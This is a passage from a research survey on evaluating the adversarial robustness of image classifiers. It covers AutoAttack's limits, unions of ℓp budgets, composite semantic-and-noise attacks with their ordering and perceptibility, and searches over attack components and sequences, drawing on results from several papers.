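Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack, and researchers have largely used it that way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses the official code as a routine part of its evaluation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training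 data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent criticism of AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They object that it tests a single ε, does not indicate how far its result is from the true worst case, and does not let the evaluator choose how much computation to use. When they varied ε for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking.

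Scionis and colleagues also built their own ensembles and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used to design them. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, their largest ensemble gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average. For one model, it lowered the figure from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack therefore remains hard to beat, six years after its release, in the setting where researchers use it most, but it can noticeably overstate robustness in others. The new ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they cannot replace Square Attack when a defense masks its gradients.

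### What the ensemble preserves and what it changes

Croce and Hein use "threat model" to mean only the set of permitted images. AutoAttack preserves the threat model in this sense. Its components run one after another, but each starts from the original image, and a result counts only if it is within ε of that image. The goal is also unchanged, because a run aimed at one wrong class still succeeds if the model predicts a different wrong class. The attack uses only the image and its label as data.

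The original threat model determines whether an attacker has the access that a combined attack needs. AutoAttack needs gradients, so it can be used to test a claim of white-box robustness. Square Attack was designed for an attacker who sees only the model's output scores, so an evaluator could not present AutoAttack's result as an improvement on Square Attack under the same threat model.

The ensemble also takes more computation than any of its components. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one component has fooled the model, so robust models take more computation to test. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes, which compute the model's output and its gradient. For ℓ∞ attacks on the 13 models, the average ranged from 192 passes per image, for a model with no robustness, to 6,691. If every component fails on an image, AutoAttack uses at least 8,800 passes, assuming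 two for each step of the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack accounts for 5,000 of them. This much computation is acceptable when the claim being tested doesn't limit how much an attacker can use.

Defenders can check every result on their own model, so having to find out which attempt succeeded is not a problem for them. They are testing the claim that no permitted change causes an error, so a single counterexample refutes it, no matter how many attempts failed first.

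A black-box attacker has to send a result to the target to check it. In the ten-image example, suppose the attacker has prepared both altered versions of every image without querying the target, perhaps on a local stand-in model. Sending only the first version of each image takes ten queries and succeeds four times. Sending the second version of the six images that failed succeeds twice more. The attacker has used 16 queries for six successes, and the target has received ten failed attempts instead of six. If only one attempt were allowed per image, the success rate would stay at 40%.

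If the attacks search by querying the target, each one the attacker runs adds to the number of queries. AutoAttack's results suggest that an attacker with few queries should use them to find out which attack works best on the target. Using the best single attack on every image usually lowered the success rate by less than half a percentage point compared with running all the attacks, while choosing the wrong one could eliminate most of it.

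### Mixing norms in one ensemble

A combined attack keeps the original limit on changes to the input only if all the attacks use the same norm and budget. An example in *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), which describes a PyTorch library of attacks, does not meet this condition. It uses the library's MultiAttack function to combine an ℓ∞ version of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 version with a budget of 0.3. Kim says that combining attacks can produce more powerful adversarial examples but does not mention that the threat model has changed.

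On a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, neither budget contains the other.

| Attack | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The ℓ∞ attack can make a change almost six times as large as the ℓ2 budget, measured in ℓ2. The ℓ2 attack can put its whole budget into one value, changing it by over nine times the ℓ∞ budget. But an ℓ2 change of 0.3 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about 0.005, well within the ℓ∞ budget. The evaluator therefore has to measure each altered image to know whether it exceeds the limit.

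Kim gives no results for this combination, so the example is not itself a silent violation. An evaluator who copied it and reported robust accuracy at 8/255 would commit one if any counted success changed a value by more than 8/255. The evaluator could preserve the original threat model by discarding those successes, or make the result a declared extension by reporting both budgets.

According to Torchattacks' *Wrappers* documentation, MultiAttack runs the attacks against the same images and labels, which implies that each attack starts from the original image. If the second attack started from the first one's output, the changes could add up to an ℓ2 size of 2.04, which is outside both budgets.

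Later examples don't mix norms. The documentation example combines two attacks with the same norm and ε. The package page, Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, also shows MultiAttack running the Carlini–Wagner attack at two settings. Both runs use the ℓ2 norm, but the attack tries to keep the change to the input small without capping it, so the evaluator still has to discard any result that exceeds the budget.

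### A union of budgets as its own threat model

An evaluator can also permit several norms from the start. For three norms, the threat model allows an altered image x′ if

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε∞ or ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε₂ or ‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ ε₁.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. If a threat model permits any change that fits at least one norm's budget, an ensemble can mix norms as long as each result meets that condition. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, so it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm. It can be lower, because attacks under different norms may cause errors on different inputs.

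*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that in some cases no single model can resist a whole union of perturbation types. In its simplified task, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that each lean slightly toward it. A small ℓ1 perturbation can reverse the strong feature, and a small ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse the lean of all the weak ones. A model that relies on either kind of feature is therefore vulnerable to one of the attacks. No classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

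They then tried adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs. Their "max" method attacks each training image in every norm and trains on the result with the highest loss. Their "avg" method trains on all the results. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), models trained against only one type of attack reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. Without a trade-off, a single model could have reached 66.2% when either attack could be used on each image. By that measure, the max method reached 61.1%, the avg method 59.4%, and the model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks 16.4%.

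On MNIST, with all three norms, union accuracy was only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. The models had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so gradient-based attacks found few adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh exposed the weakness with attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. An ensemble that covers several norms but contains only gradient-based attacks would have missed it.

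In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) argued that the max and avg methods are weak because each attack searches its own region without using the others. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), tries one step in each norm, moves each candidate back within its norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss before the next step. Every candidate fits one of the budgets, so the attack stays within the union even when it switches between norms.

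The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for budgets of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1). They tested 1,000 images, ran most attacks with 10 random restarts, and scored each image by its worst result.

| Attacks used in the test | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Max | Avg | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 50.7% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| ℓ2 | 57.3% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| ℓ1 | 16.0% | 39.4% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
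| All | 15.6% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

MSD also did best on MNIST, with 58.4% against 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. Max did better than avg on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, which suggests that neither is dependable. These CIFAR-10 figures are lower than Tramèr and Boneh's at least partly because the budgets are larger and include a third norm, so comparing the two sets of results does not show which training method is better.

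In the first column, the effect of adding a norm depends on the norm. This model did better against ℓ2 attacks than against the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained on, so adding an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.3, as in the Torchattacks example, might barely have changed its score. Adding ℓ1 attacks, however, removed more than two-thirds of its apparent robustness.

Later attacks lowered the estimates for MSD's approach too. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms. The model kept 41.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, 58.9% under ℓ2 and 35.5% under ℓ∞, so its union accuracy is at most 35.5%. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets matched those in the table, but the ℓ∞ budget was slightly larger, at 8/255 instead of 0.03.

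The same data set a ceiling on union accuracy for each of the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested. One of the strongest models against ℓ∞ attacks had 67.8% accuracy under those attacks but only 10.3% under ℓ1 attacks. A model trained only against ℓ2 attacks had the highest ceiling, 43.1%. Its true union accuracy may be lower, and the models differ in more than their training norms, but training on a union evidently does not guarantee the best result on it.

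*S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the model's weights to an existing method of training against several norms. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, for two sets of budgets. The first set is 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, and the second is 12, 1.5 and 8/255.

In the first set, the ℓ∞ budget adds nothing to the threat model. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 change of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget already permits every change that the ℓ∞ budget does. An ℓ∞ attack might still find an error that the ℓ2 attack missed. In the second set, the ℓ∞ budget permits ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 1.5, so each of the three budgets permits some changes that the other two don't.

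## Applying several kinds of change to one input

Under a union of budgets, the attacker picks one kind of change for each image. An attacker who may apply several kinds to the same image is more powerful, because the changes add up and because combining them can produce images that no single kind could.

### How changes add up

As the noise and tint attacks showed, changes applied in sequence can add up. If the steps from x to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ each have a size of at most ε in the same norm, the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) gives

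‖x₂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + ‖x₁ − x‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

With ε = 0.03, for example, two steps can take a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.56.

Projection, which keeps PGD within its budget, prevents this. After the second step, the attacker replaces x₂ with the nearest image within ε of the original x. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means moving each pixel value to the nearest permitted one, so 0.56 becomes 0.53. For the ℓ2 norm, the attacker shrinks the whole change by a single factor. If only two pixels have changed, by 0.06 and 0.08, the change has an ℓ2 size of 0.10, so a budget of 0.05 requires halving both changes, to 0.03 and 0.04. The attacker has to measure the distance from x, because x₂ is already within ε of x₁ and projecting around x₁ would change nothing.

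Projection doesn't work well for changes such as rotation. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change the pixels along an object's edge from nearly black to nearly white, and moving every pixel back to within 0.03 of its old value would remove most of the rotation. Researchers who combine pixel noise with rotation or recoloring therefore usually limit each change separately and set no limit on the total.

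### Either change or both

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of images that two kinds of change can reach from x. A best-of attacker can reach the union S₁ ∪ S₂. If each kind of change includes the option of changing nothing, an attacker who applies one and then the other can reach the whole union and usually much more. A model that resists every image in the union may still fail on the additional images.

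*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) proves that, in a simple case, combining two threat models allows changes that neither allows alone. The first is an additive threat model, in which the attacker changes each pixel by its own amount. The second is a functional threat model, in which the attacker applies the same function to every pixel, so pixels that start with the same value also end with the same value. These uniform changes are harder to notice, so the limits on them can be looser.

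Their theorem concerns a grayscale image with at least two pixels. The additive attacker may change each pixel by up to ε₁. The functional attacker may multiply all pixels by one factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. If at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, an attacker who scales the image and then adds noise can produce images that neither attacker could produce alone.

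With ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1, noise alone can move a pixel of value 0.8 to anywhere between 0.77 and 0.83, and scaling alone can move it to anywhere between 0.72 and 0.88. Scaling by 0.9 and then subtracting 0.03 gives 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69, which is outside both ranges.

The proof uses a less obvious case, in which no pixel moves further than scaling alone would allow. Suppose two pixels are 0.5 and 0.8. Scaling by 0.9 gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the darker pixel gives 0.48 and 0.72. Noise alone could not have moved the brighter pixel by 0.08, and scaling alone would have multiplied both pixels by the same factor, rather than one by 0.96 and the other by 0.90. Combining them therefore permits new patterns of change as well as bigger changes.

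A larger set of permitted images does not necessarily contain more errors. Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who splits a single budget, spending a share β on one kind of change and 1 − β on another. Against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, splitting the budget between two norms gains nothing. If full-strength ℓ∞ noise lowers the correct class's score by a, and full-strength ℓ1 noise lowers it by b, the split lowers it by βa + (1 − β)b, a weighted average that cannot exceed the larger of a and b. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved much the same way. An attacker who gets both budgets in full lowers the linear classifier's score by a + b, but only because the total budget is larger.

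For their simplified task, Tramèr and Boneh proved that splitting the budget between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts can beat using all of it on either one, even against a linear classifier. A likely reason is that the harm from a shift does not shrink in proportion to the budget. For example, the worst of 25 positions for an object is often nearly as bad as the worst of 49.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested combinations on CIFAR-10. Their attack, ReColorAdv, replaces each color with a nearby one according to a single smooth function. They combined it with ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255 and with the existing attack StAdv, which slightly shifts pixel positions. They applied the changes in sequence but adjusted them together. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained with TRADES, a defense designed for additive noise.

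| Changes applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Recoloring | 59.2% |
| Noise | 53.6% |
| Shifting | 26.6% |
| Recoloring and noise | 22.0% |
| Recoloring and shifting | 17.5% |
| Noise and shifting | 8.6% |
| All three | 5.7% |

By these figures, the combination beats a best-of attack. Recoloring alone fooled the model on 25.2% of the images, and noise alone on 30.8%. Even if the two never fooled it on the same image, a best-of attack would have left accuracy at 28.4%. Applying both lowered it to 22.0%, so the model classified at least 6.4% of the images correctly under each change alone but not under both together.

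These results don't refute a claim of robustness to ℓ∞ noise, because recoloring and shifting can change pixels by more than the 8/255 bound. Laidlaw and Feizi present the combination as a new, larger threat model.

### Six changes in sequence

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined ℓ∞ noise with five semantic changes, which may alter many pixels a great deal but should leave the picture's subject recognizable. They call the result a composite adversarial attack. Mao and colleagues had already given that name to a different method, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for the best combination of existing attacks.

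| Change | What the attacker chooses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | How far to turn all colors around the color wheel | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | A factor for the strength of the colors | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | An amount to add to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | A factor for every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | An angle | −10° to 10° |
| ℓ∞ noise | A separate amount for each pixel value | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

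Each semantic change depends on a single number δ, so the attacker can search for its worst value much as PGD searches for the worst noise. Hsiung and colleagues call this component-wise PGD. At each step, the attacker checks whether raising or lowering δ would increase the model's loss L, moves δ that way by a fixed amount α, and clips it to its limits:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ)).

In these experiments, the rotation search takes ten steps of 2.5° from a random starting angle. If the search starts at 4° and the loss keeps rising with the angle, the attacker tries 6.5°, then 9°, then stops at the limit of 10°. The next change starts from the rotated image. Adjusting all the changes at once generally worked less well than adjusting them in turn. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise, it lowered the six-part attack's success rate from 95.8% to 72.0%, probably because searching over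 so many values at once is harder.

The attacker also has to choose the order of the changes, and six changes can be ordered in 720 ways. Hsiung and colleagues use a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each change. At each position, they blend the results of all the changes according to the weights. They then adjust the weights to raise the model's loss on the blended image, and choose the order that best fits the table. If the model still classifies the image correctly after the attack, they update the order and try again, up to five times, so the method is partly a search for the best of several orders.

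They also built a defense, generalized adversarial training, which trains the model on images altered by the composite attack. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from models that already resisted ℓ∞ noise. The table compares the robust accuracy of three models on ImageNet, a large photo dataset with 1,000 classes.

| Changes applied | Ordinary training | Training on ℓ∞ noise | Generalized adversarial training |
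|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| All five semantic changes | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 0.0% | 33.5% | 25.2% |
| All six | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Training on ℓ∞ noise gave no protection against the five semantic changes. The resulting model did worse against all of them than the model with ordinary training, partly because it was less accurate to begin with. Generalized adversarial training helped much more against semantic changes but did eight points worse against noise alone. *TaFD* (2026) describes resistance to noise and resistance to semantic changes as conflicting training goals, since the first requires a model to ignore fine local detail and the second requires it to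 ignore broad changes across the picture.

On CIFAR-10, the sequence lowered accuracy far more than a best-of attack could have. The five semantic changes, applied separately to a model trained on ℓ∞ noise, lowered its accuracy from 87.0% by 16.2, 2.2, 7.5, 10.0 and 7.1 points. Even if no two changes had fooled the model on the same image, a best-of attack would have left accuracy at 44.0%, whereas the sequence left it at 21.3%. The model therefore classified at least 22.7% of the images correctly under each change alone but not under the combination. The sequence involved more searching, but ten steps should usually be enough to find a damaging value of the one number that controls each change.

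### Why the order matters

Applying the same changes in a different order can produce a different image. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.9, raising the brightness by 0.2 takes it to 1.0, the maximum, and a contrast factor of 0.7 then lowers it to 0.70. If the contrast change comes first, the pixel goes to 0.63 and then to 0.83.

Hsiung and colleagues paired ℓ∞ noise with each semantic change, applying the two in both orders. These are the pairs' success rates against the ImageNet model trained on ℓ∞ noise. Noise alone succeeded against that model 46.3% of the time.

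| Change paired with noise | Noise applied last | Noise applied first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

In every pair, the attack worked better when the noise came last. This may be because the attacker fits the noise to the current image, so a later rotation or contrast change can spoil the fit. In one example from the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the model correctly classified a photograph of a warplane when the noise came before all five semantic changes. It misclassified the photograph when the noise was moved to fourth place and the other changes stayed in the same order.

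Choosing the order well matters more when an attack combines more changes. The six-part attack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise to 10.8% with random orders and 3.7% with chosen orders. An evaluator who fixes one arbitrary order will therefore tend to overstate robustness.

Order can also affect whether an attack stays within its limits. If the attacker adds noise of 4/255 and then multiplies the image by 1.3, the noise in the final image is 5.2/255. This attack allows that because its limits apply to each step, but it would violate a threat model that limits noise in the final image to 4/255. A composite threat model should therefore specify which orders it permits and where in the sequence each limit applies.

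### Does the picture still show the same thing?

A changed image is an adversarial example only if its original label is still correct. A small enough norm bound makes this a safe assumption for most photographs. Stacked changes can make the label wrong even when each change is small, although researchers often assume otherwise.

The brightness and contrast limits in the composite attack show why. Adding 0.2 to every pixel value turns everything at or above 0.80 white, and multiplying by 1.3 turns everything at or above 0.77 white. Doing both, brightness first, turns everything at or above 0.57 white. In a photo of a polar bear on snow, that could erase the bear, although both changes are within their limits. A hue change can instead make an object look like a different one. For example, an orange that has been turned yellow can look like a lemon, and ImageNet has a class for each.

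*NAPPure* (2025), a defense that tries to undo an attacker's changes, was tested against an attack that combined four kinds of change. Each was weaker than it would have been alone, to avoid altering the meaning of the image. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) applied combinations of noise, blur, brightness and pixelation to photographs, and combinations of edits to text and code. Many combinations degraded the inputs unrealistically, but resemblance to the original did not fall steadily as the number of changes rose, so the number of changes is not a reliable guide to how closely an input still resembles the original.

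Laidlaw and Feizi offer some evidence that stacking can be harmless. They measured the visible difference with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images and tends to agree with human judgments of similarity. Adding noise to recoloring barely increased this difference and sometimes reduced it, because the attacker can use less of each change for the same success rate. This is encouraging for mild combinations, but the result depends on an automatic measure and covers only two kinds of change, not six.

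### What people notice

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines a successful attack without norm bounds by three conditions: people would give the altered image the same label as the original, the model gets it wrong, and people do not notice that it has been altered. The study tested the third condition by asking people directly.

The study ran six attacks, one at a time, against an ImageNet classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ noise of 4/255. Three change colors, and three use diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. The study used ratings from 346 people who had passed tests for color blindness and task comprehension. Each person saw images from only one attack and rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, along with six attention checks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

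Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two things are alike, so Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2. They chose this margin by drawing repeated samples of 50 participants and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied.

| Attack | Method | Success against the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
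|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolors chosen regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolors regions using colors typical of such objects | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

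All six attacks failed the test. Even AdvPP, the hardest to spot, had a gap of 1.11, more than five times the margin. Natural Color Fool fooled the model most often and was also the easiest for people to detect, yet it scored best overall on automatic measures of image quality. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, the one that best matched people's judgments rarely had a correlation with them above 0.3. This weak correlation is a reason for caution about the LPIPS result.

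The test was demanding because participants knew they were looking for altered images, and because attacking a model trained to resist noise requires larger changes. Someone scrolling past the same pictures might notice less.

The study undermines the premise that each change in a stack is invisible on its own. Its closest match to the composite attack is SemanticAdv, which shifts hue and saturation together, though with different settings, and participants could tell that the images had been altered. The study did not test longer sequences, so it does not show how quickly visibility increases as changes accumulate. It also did not have participants identify what the pictures showed. A green lizard obviously tinted red is still a lizard, and an attack on a content filter may only need the content to stay recognizable. The results therefore count against claims that these attacks are imperceptible,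 but do not show whether the original labels still apply.

### Realistic combinations and hand-picked limits

The main argument for composite threat models is that changes rarely occur one at a time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a camera facing both bad weather and poor lens contrast, and says that data showing such combinations can be hard to obtain. Arif and colleagues make a similar argument for driving and medical imaging. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), an online demonstration and leaderboard for the composite attack, compares a brightness change to adjusting a camera's aperture and a hue change to fitting a filter.

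An attack named for one kind of change may also make another. *StyleAT* (2026) found that some established semantic attacks on face recognition may add imperceptible pixel noise along with the visible edit. It therefore trained its models on edited faces with added noise.

CARBEN's results show that the choice of threat model can greatly change how models rank. In 2022, the top CIFAR-10 model on its leaderboard, trained with generalized adversarial training, had 41.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 21.7% under all six changes. The third-place model had 66.1% and 4.9%. Across ten leading models from RobustBench, the rank correlation between AutoAttack and the composite attack was 0.16 for the five semantic changes and 0.38 for all six, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a model that does well against ℓ∞ noise can still do poorly against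 combinations.

The composite attack may not resemble what a deployed system will face. Rain and a dirty lens do occur together, but not in a combination chosen to be the worst for the model. An attacker who uses the model's gradients to find that combination needs white-box access, which CARBEN assumes. The attack searches for the worst case within certain limits, and its realism depends on those limits.

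Hsiung and colleagues chose the limits by hand. The hue range covers the entire color wheel, so hue is effectively unlimited, and it is also the most damaging of the five semantic changes. Changing hue alone lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet model trained on ℓ∞ noise by 24.3 points, compared with 53.4 points for all five changes together. A narrower hue range could therefore raise the reported accuracy considerably and perhaps change the models' ranking.

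Researchers also chose the 8/255 limit by hand, so the same objection applies to ℓ∞ attacks. But an ℓ∞ threat model has only one number to dispute, while the composite model has six ranges and the order in which the changes are applied. Reporting the result for each change alone, as Hsiung and colleagues do, at least lets readers see which limit matters most. Arif and colleagues avoid a single cutoff. With four kinds of change at six levels each, including no change, they tested all 1,296 combinations and looked for those that no other combination beats on both damage to the model and resemblance to the original. These included combinations of one to four changes. But they measured resemblance automatically, and Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest that such measures can be misleading.

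Human judgments could provide a firmer basis for the limits. An evaluator could show people images with stacked changes at increasing strengths, ask what each image depicts, and set the limits just below the point where their answers begin to change. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one of their studies costs about £215, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

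## Building a new attack from parts of existing ones

The parts of a merged attack usually come from attacks that assume the same access. The main risk is therefore that the merged attack exceeds the threat model's compute budget, because finding out which parts work well together takes computation.

### Surfaces and travelers

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits white-box attacks into a surface and a traveler. The surface is the information that guides the attack, mainly how the model's output responds to a small change in each input value. The traveler is the procedure that uses this information to change the input step by step. Each consists of smaller parts that an evaluator can swap.

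| Part | Belongs to | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Surface | 4 |
| Saliency map, a rule for weighting the input values by their influence | Surface | 3, including none |
| Norm that shapes each step | Surface | 3 (ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) |
| Random starting point | Traveler | 2 (on or off) |
| Change of variables, a substitution that keeps values in the valid range | Traveler | 2 (on or off) |
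| Optimizer, the rule for taking each step | Traveler | 4 |

The ℓ0 norm counts how many values have changed, however large each change is. Multiplying the number of options for each part gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight of these already existed, including PGD and the three gradient-based components of AutoAttack, and the other 568 were new. PGD differs from an older attack, the basic iterative method, only in its random starting point.

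Some of the new attacks beat the existing ones. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured how large a change each attack needed to push a model's accuracy below 1%. Among ℓ2 attacks, 68 new ones needed a smaller change than the best existing one, and the best of them needed a change half as large. Among ℓ∞ attacks, the best new one needed a change only 8% smaller than the best existing one.

Two existing ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, failed this test because neither got accuracy below 1%, even though both lowered it steeply with tiny changes. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore preferred to compare attacks over the whole range of budgets. Their benchmark is the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a theoretical attack that uses, at each budget, whichever real attack leaves the model with the lowest accuracy. They rank a real attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the benchmark's, with smaller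 areas ranking higher.

Take two attacks at three budgets.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack A | Accuracy under attack B | Pareto Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Attack A is behind the benchmark by 0, 10 and 15 points at the three budgets, for a total of 25. Attack B is behind by 30, 0 and 0, for a total of 30. Attack A therefore ranks higher, although B is stronger at two of the three budgets. The ranking favors attacks that are never far from the best, which may not suit an evaluator who cares about only one budget.

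An attacker could not run the Pareto Ensemble Attack within its stated budget. Choosing the best attack at each budget requires the results of all 576 attacks, but the benchmark counts only the budget used by the chosen one. The Pareto Ensemble Attack also uses the same attack on every input at a given budget, whereas AutoAttack keeps the best result for each image. Keeping the best result from the same 576 attacks for each input could therefore lower accuracy further.

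Sheatsley and colleagues also included computing time in the budget:

budget used = size of the change + θ × computing time.

At θ = 0, time doesn't affect the score, which is the usual assumption. Higher values, tested up to 2, represent attackers who care more about speed. The score is useful for ranking attacks, but it can't replace the preservation test, because a sum lets speed offset a large change, while a threat model with separate limits does not.

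### No attack was best everywhere

None of the 576 attacks matched the Pareto Ensemble Attack across all budgets. Attacks that did well under one norm often did badly under another, especially when the two norms were ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Giving more weight to computing time changed the ℓ0 rankings considerably but barely affected the ℓ∞ rankings. The study covered seven datasets, including phishing pages, network traffic and malware, and the rankings on CIFAR-10 did not resemble those on any of the other six.

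Adversarial training had one of the largest effects on how attacks ranked. For ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, ignoring time, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained model. An evaluator who chose a merged attack by testing it on undefended models could therefore have picked one of the worst for testing a defense.

How much a single part helped also depended on the model. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy loss beat the DLR loss in 96% of paired comparisons, 45 percentage points more often than on ordinary models. In AutoAttack, the version with DLR loss had been more reliable. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did well because the defenders had used the same loss to train the models. The change of variables had the most consistent effect. In all 86 statistically significant comparisons involving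 it, attacks did better without it.

All 576 attacks assume white-box access, so swapping parts among them doesn't change that assumption, but it can affect the rest of the threat model. A random starting point slightly changes nearly every pixel, which is harmless under an ℓ∞ limit but uses up most of an ℓ0 budget before the first step. Some saliency maps need the gradient of every class score instead of the gradient of a single loss, so the computation they require grows with the number of classes. Adding one to an attack that needs little computation may greatly increase that amount, even if the perturbation budget stays the same.

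Parts designed for one norm can also work under another. In half of the 42 significant comparisons under ℓ2 limits, attacks with ℓ∞ steps beat those with ℓ2 steps. An attack with ℓ∞ steps still fits the ℓ2 threat model if its final change, measured in ℓ2, is within the limit.

### Searching for the best sequence

Trying every combination works when an attack has six parts with a few options each. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched a much larger set of possibilities in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*. They kept each attack whole and looked for the best order in which to run several, starting each from the previous one's output. They also searched over each attack's maximum change and number of steps, with eight possible values for each setting.

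For ℓ∞ attacks, each position in the sequence could hold one of six attacks or nothing. There were 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 options per position in total, and about 90 million sequences of length three. Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them, to search for sequences that fooled the model often and required few gradient computations.

The best ℓ∞ sequence had three stages, each allowed a change of 8/255. Without a further check, the total could have reached 24/255. Between stages, Mao and colleagues therefore measured the accumulated change and, if it exceeded the overall limit of ε = 8/255, projected the image back to within ε of the original. The final image stayed within that limit.

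The table shows results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The ensemble in the second row is a best-of combination that Mao and colleagues also chose by searching.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack in the pool | 50.12% | 900 |
| Best ensemble from the pool | 49.58% | 800 |
| Best sequence from the pool | 49.18% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |

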